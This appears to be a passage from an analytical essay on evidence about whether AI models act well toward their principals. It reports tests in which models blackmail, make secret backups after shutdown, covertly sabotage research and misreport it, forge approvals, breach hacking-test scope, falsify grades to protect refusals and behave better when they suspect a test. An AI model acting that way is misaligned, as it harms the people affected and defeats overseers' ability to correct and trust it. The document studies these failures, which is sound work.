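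Confusion about the company's wishes explains little of this behavior. When the researchers explicitly told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage, it still did so in 37% of runs. Models often wrote that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead. They could identify what people wanted of them, but this had too little effect on what they did. The assigned goal made a big difference. Claude Opus 4 leaked documents in 84% of runs when its goal was to promote individual autonomy, but in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first.

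Role-play is a more serious possibility. The emails put the affair and the deadline side by side, as a thriller might, and the researchers had repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people". So the 96% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, and Anthropic knew of no such case outside its tests.

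Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found further evidence of role-play. In a similar scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems tend to in fiction. If they are right, the behaviour is less sinister but still harmful, because a blackmail email does the same damage even if the sender is playing a part.

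Later Claude models do much better. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter post on the same research, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar dilemmas, so their scores partly reflect practice. It did not train later models on such dilemmas, though their training data may have included descriptions of the test, which was public by then.

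In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe a case that looks more like self-preservation. They told Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to act as an independent software agent and to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the shutdown came, the model made a public backup of its memory. It removed the backup when the operator told it to, but secretly made another. It had no obvious task left to protect. But this is a single case from a search for bad behaviour, and the model may have been playing the part of a rebellious AI.

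### When nobody seems to be watching

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to work out, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. In 500 runs of the blackmail scenario, it decided that it was in a test 65% of the time and that the situation was real 21% of the time. It resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of the runs it judged to be tests and 55% of those it judged to be real, whereas a steward would have behaved equally well in both.

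But the researchers did not control what the model believed. It may have decided that the situation was real mainly in runs where it was already taking the plot seriously, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Even if it had used blackmail in every run where it gave no verdict, the overall rate would have been about 30%, compared with 86% or more without the question. So raising the possibility of a test seems to have prevented most of the blackmail.

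Lynch and colleagues gave 12 models a chance to interfere with research secretly. In their scenario, an AI company planned to alter a model in a way that might stop it from reporting on its internal states. The AI system running the project had objected, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it prevented the alteration, reported a successful run, and admitted the truth only when the project leader asked detailed questions.

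Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, secretly interfered once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs, but they often overrode the decision and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.7 in 2. Telling the team matters in practice because a principal who knows about a change can reverse it.

Gemini was deceitful in this scenario but gained nothing for itself, so its conduct was not opportunism in Williamson's sense. It resembles Jensen's altruist, who has good intentions but an aim of her own. Suspecting a test did not obviously make Gemini behave better. It mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs, and it interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8.

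OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes another kind of test, which checks whether models will exceed their permitted limits to finish hard or impossible tasks. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The most likely explanation for the older model's failures is that it gave too much weight to the task, since breaking the limits could help it finish. The newer model's score suggests that developers can correct this quickly, at least in tests they design themselves. OpenAI based its test on an earlier incident, so the company already knew what kind of failure to train against.

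Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, so confusion probably explains much of their behavior. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe.

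Confusion less fully explains the behavior of Claude Mythos 5 in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI had allowed internet access deliberately, not through a configuration mistake, but the model could still have mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. It may also have given too much weight to getting the data. A system that weights its task so heavily that it disregards everyone else is hard to distinguish from an indifferent one, and the people it harms would see no difference.

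In June, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour in its own alignment tests roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had raised the rated risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low because of the incidents in hacking tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively accepted the rating of "low" for the next model.

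### Whether models admit failures and report honestly

Self-interest should lead a system to hide anything that could count against it, and Lynch and colleagues describe a case consistent with this. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a security agent in a simulated company, introduced security procedures without permission and forged a colleague's name as the approver. After learning that it could lose some of its access for making unauthorized changes, it deleted files. But it may have been protecting its access only to continue its security work, so a system with a goal but no self-interest might have done the same.

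Smaller lapses would be even harder to interpret. Suppose a system doesn't mention that a missing file blocked its work, but starts to report such obstacles once its instructions remind it to. A bad habit seems more likely than deliberate concealment, because a system determined to hide its failures would probably ignore the reminder. Training could create such a habit by rewarding work that looks complete. But a system that wanted only approval would also respond to the reminder, because it would learn from the instructions what its user approved of.

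Lynch and colleagues tested honesty more directly. Developers often have one model grade another's behaviour, then use the grades in training. The researchers gave various models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because it would have helped with mass surveillance. The graders had to say only whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, and the right answer was always no.

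In one version, the prompt said that developers would use a "no" to train future models not to refuse. Claude Mythos Preview wrongly answered "yes" 86% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 74%. In another version, a "yes" would discourage such refusals, so a truthful "no" would help preserve them, and the error rates fell to 17% and 3%. Both versions used the same conversations and question, so a misunderstanding of the question cannot explain the difference.

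Some of the errors arose because the definition was loose enough that graders sometimes argued Sonnet had complied with a higher instruction to behave ethically. A stricter definition cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 7%. In a separate version that kept the looser definition but let graders decline to answer, Opus 4.8 still answered wrongly 17% of the time. Before either change, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had much lower error rates, at 11% and 1%, but the researchers had chosen conversations about values that Claude models tend to defend.

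*Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that the model raised its rating by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale when told that Claude had written the text. Yet the same model often gave false answers to protect refusals that it considered right, so the graders were not simply favouring Claude. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning mentioned the effect on future versions of itself, so it may have partly wanted to preserve its own values. A developer cannot rely on a grader that falsifies its reports, even for a good cause.

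A model can also be too loyal to its user, serving them at other people's expense, like an executive who keeps quiet about a dangerous product to protect the company. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, the founder of a failing company had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide the payment from his investors. GPT-5.5 falsified or removed records for him in 13 of 20 runs, and DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

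It is unclear whether GPT-5.5 understood what it was doing. In the run that the researchers describe most fully, it helped and never mentioned fraud. In other runs it recognized the problem and refused to help, and in some it warned the investors from the founder's own computer. Because its behavior varied so much within one scenario, it is hard to attribute a consistent loyalty to the model.

### Whether good conduct carries over to new situations

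Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 to behave better. They measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table gives the average rate.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
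| A larger set of the same | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 1% |

The model learned surprisingly little from about 10,000 examples of an AI system behaving well in nearly the same situation, but it learned much more when the examples included good reasons. The most encouraging result came from training on conversations in which the user faced the temptation and the AI system only gave advice. This training should not have helped much if the model had merely learned to recognize and avoid traps. It also needed only about a twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of dilemmas.

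Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should behave and why. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers left out the rewriting, misbehaviour rose from 1% to 19%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

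The researchers also ran a broader automated audit of the models' behaviour. Training on the advice conversations reduced misbehaviour in that audit, but training on similar dilemmas did not. The same thing happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released. It had practised on similar dilemmas and hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. An employer who trained staff to pass one particular honesty test might likewise find that they still misbehaved in other situations.

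Other evidence on how far such training carries over is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems look for ways to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the AI systems had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings can both hold because Chen and colleagues were reporting their most successful methods on failures that researchers already knew how to measure.

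Even training that carries over widely may not make a model care. Kutasov and colleagues found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. The models may have learned to portray a character with good values without fully adopting those values, much as a new manager can describe the company's culture before adopting it. A consistent portrayal would serve users just as well, but the blackmail scenario suggests that an unfamiliar situation can bring out a different character.

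### Untrained defaults and trained behaviour

The models in Anthropic's 2025 study had already been through safety training, so their behaviour does not show what an AI system does by default when nobody has tried to make it care. Kutasov and colleagues looked for something closer to a default. They considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, whether training for other skills had encouraged it, or whether safety training had left gaps, and concluded that gaps were largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without tools such as email, so in an unfamiliar role the model fell back on what it had learned from predicting text.

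If they are right, the closest thing to an untrained default is a mixture of characters from human writing, including the treacherous AI systems of science fiction. That is closer to LawZero's account of imitation than to the prediction of indifference. It also means developers can change the default, as the experiment with stories about admirable AI systems suggests.

But the researchers did less to rule out training for other skills. They point out that behaviour improved during a later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for its conduct. The tasks in that stage were designed to make the model harmless, so the improvement is weak evidence of what happens when developers spend months rewarding a model for finishing difficult programming work. That kind of training seems more likely to produce a system that puts its task above everything else, and the researchers say their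 methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

The evidence about trained systems is better but covers only existing models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said he thought most language models of the time were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is about systems far more capable than any in these experiments, so good behaviour in today's models is evidence against it only to the extent that the same training will keep working on those systems.

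### Models that suspect a test

Nearly all of this evidence comes from artificial situations, and models are getting better at recognizing them. In the earlier example, 300 tests without a mistake raised the odds that the system cares to about 20 to 1, assuming that an approval-seeking system would make a mistake in 1% of tests. If that system recognizes nine tests in ten and never makes a mistake in those, its chance of a mistake falls to 0.1% per test, and 300 tests without a mistake raise the odds only to about 1.35 to 1. The developer would need about 3,000 tests to get back to 20 to 1.

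LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's findings on the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits. In 43% of the audits, Anthropic found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

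A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well because it thinks somebody is checking, as Claude Opus 4 seems to have done. It might also behave badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt, as a kind person may betray a friend in a board game. Awareness of a test therefore makes both good and bad results harder to interpret, but it does not prove deceit.

Researchers can sometimes measure how test awareness affects a model's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of test awareness raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Some of its good behaviour apparently depended on suspecting a test, though the procedure may also have disturbed other parts of its reasoning. The 7% rate is still far below Claude Opus 4's 96% in the original scenario, so test awareness does not explain most of the improvement, unless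 the procedure left much of that awareness in place.

Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to check whether it suspects a test. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so it could suspect a test without writing that down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety case that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

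Better tests may not remove the difficulty entirely. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, argues that an advanced system must behave well even when it could successfully go rogue. Developers cannot safely give a powerful system that chance to test it. They have to judge it from situations in which it could not succeed, and a system that can tell the difference may behave differently in each. A board has a similar problem when it promotes a deputy who has never had the power to ruin the company, but it can usually dismiss him if he turns out to be a bad choice.
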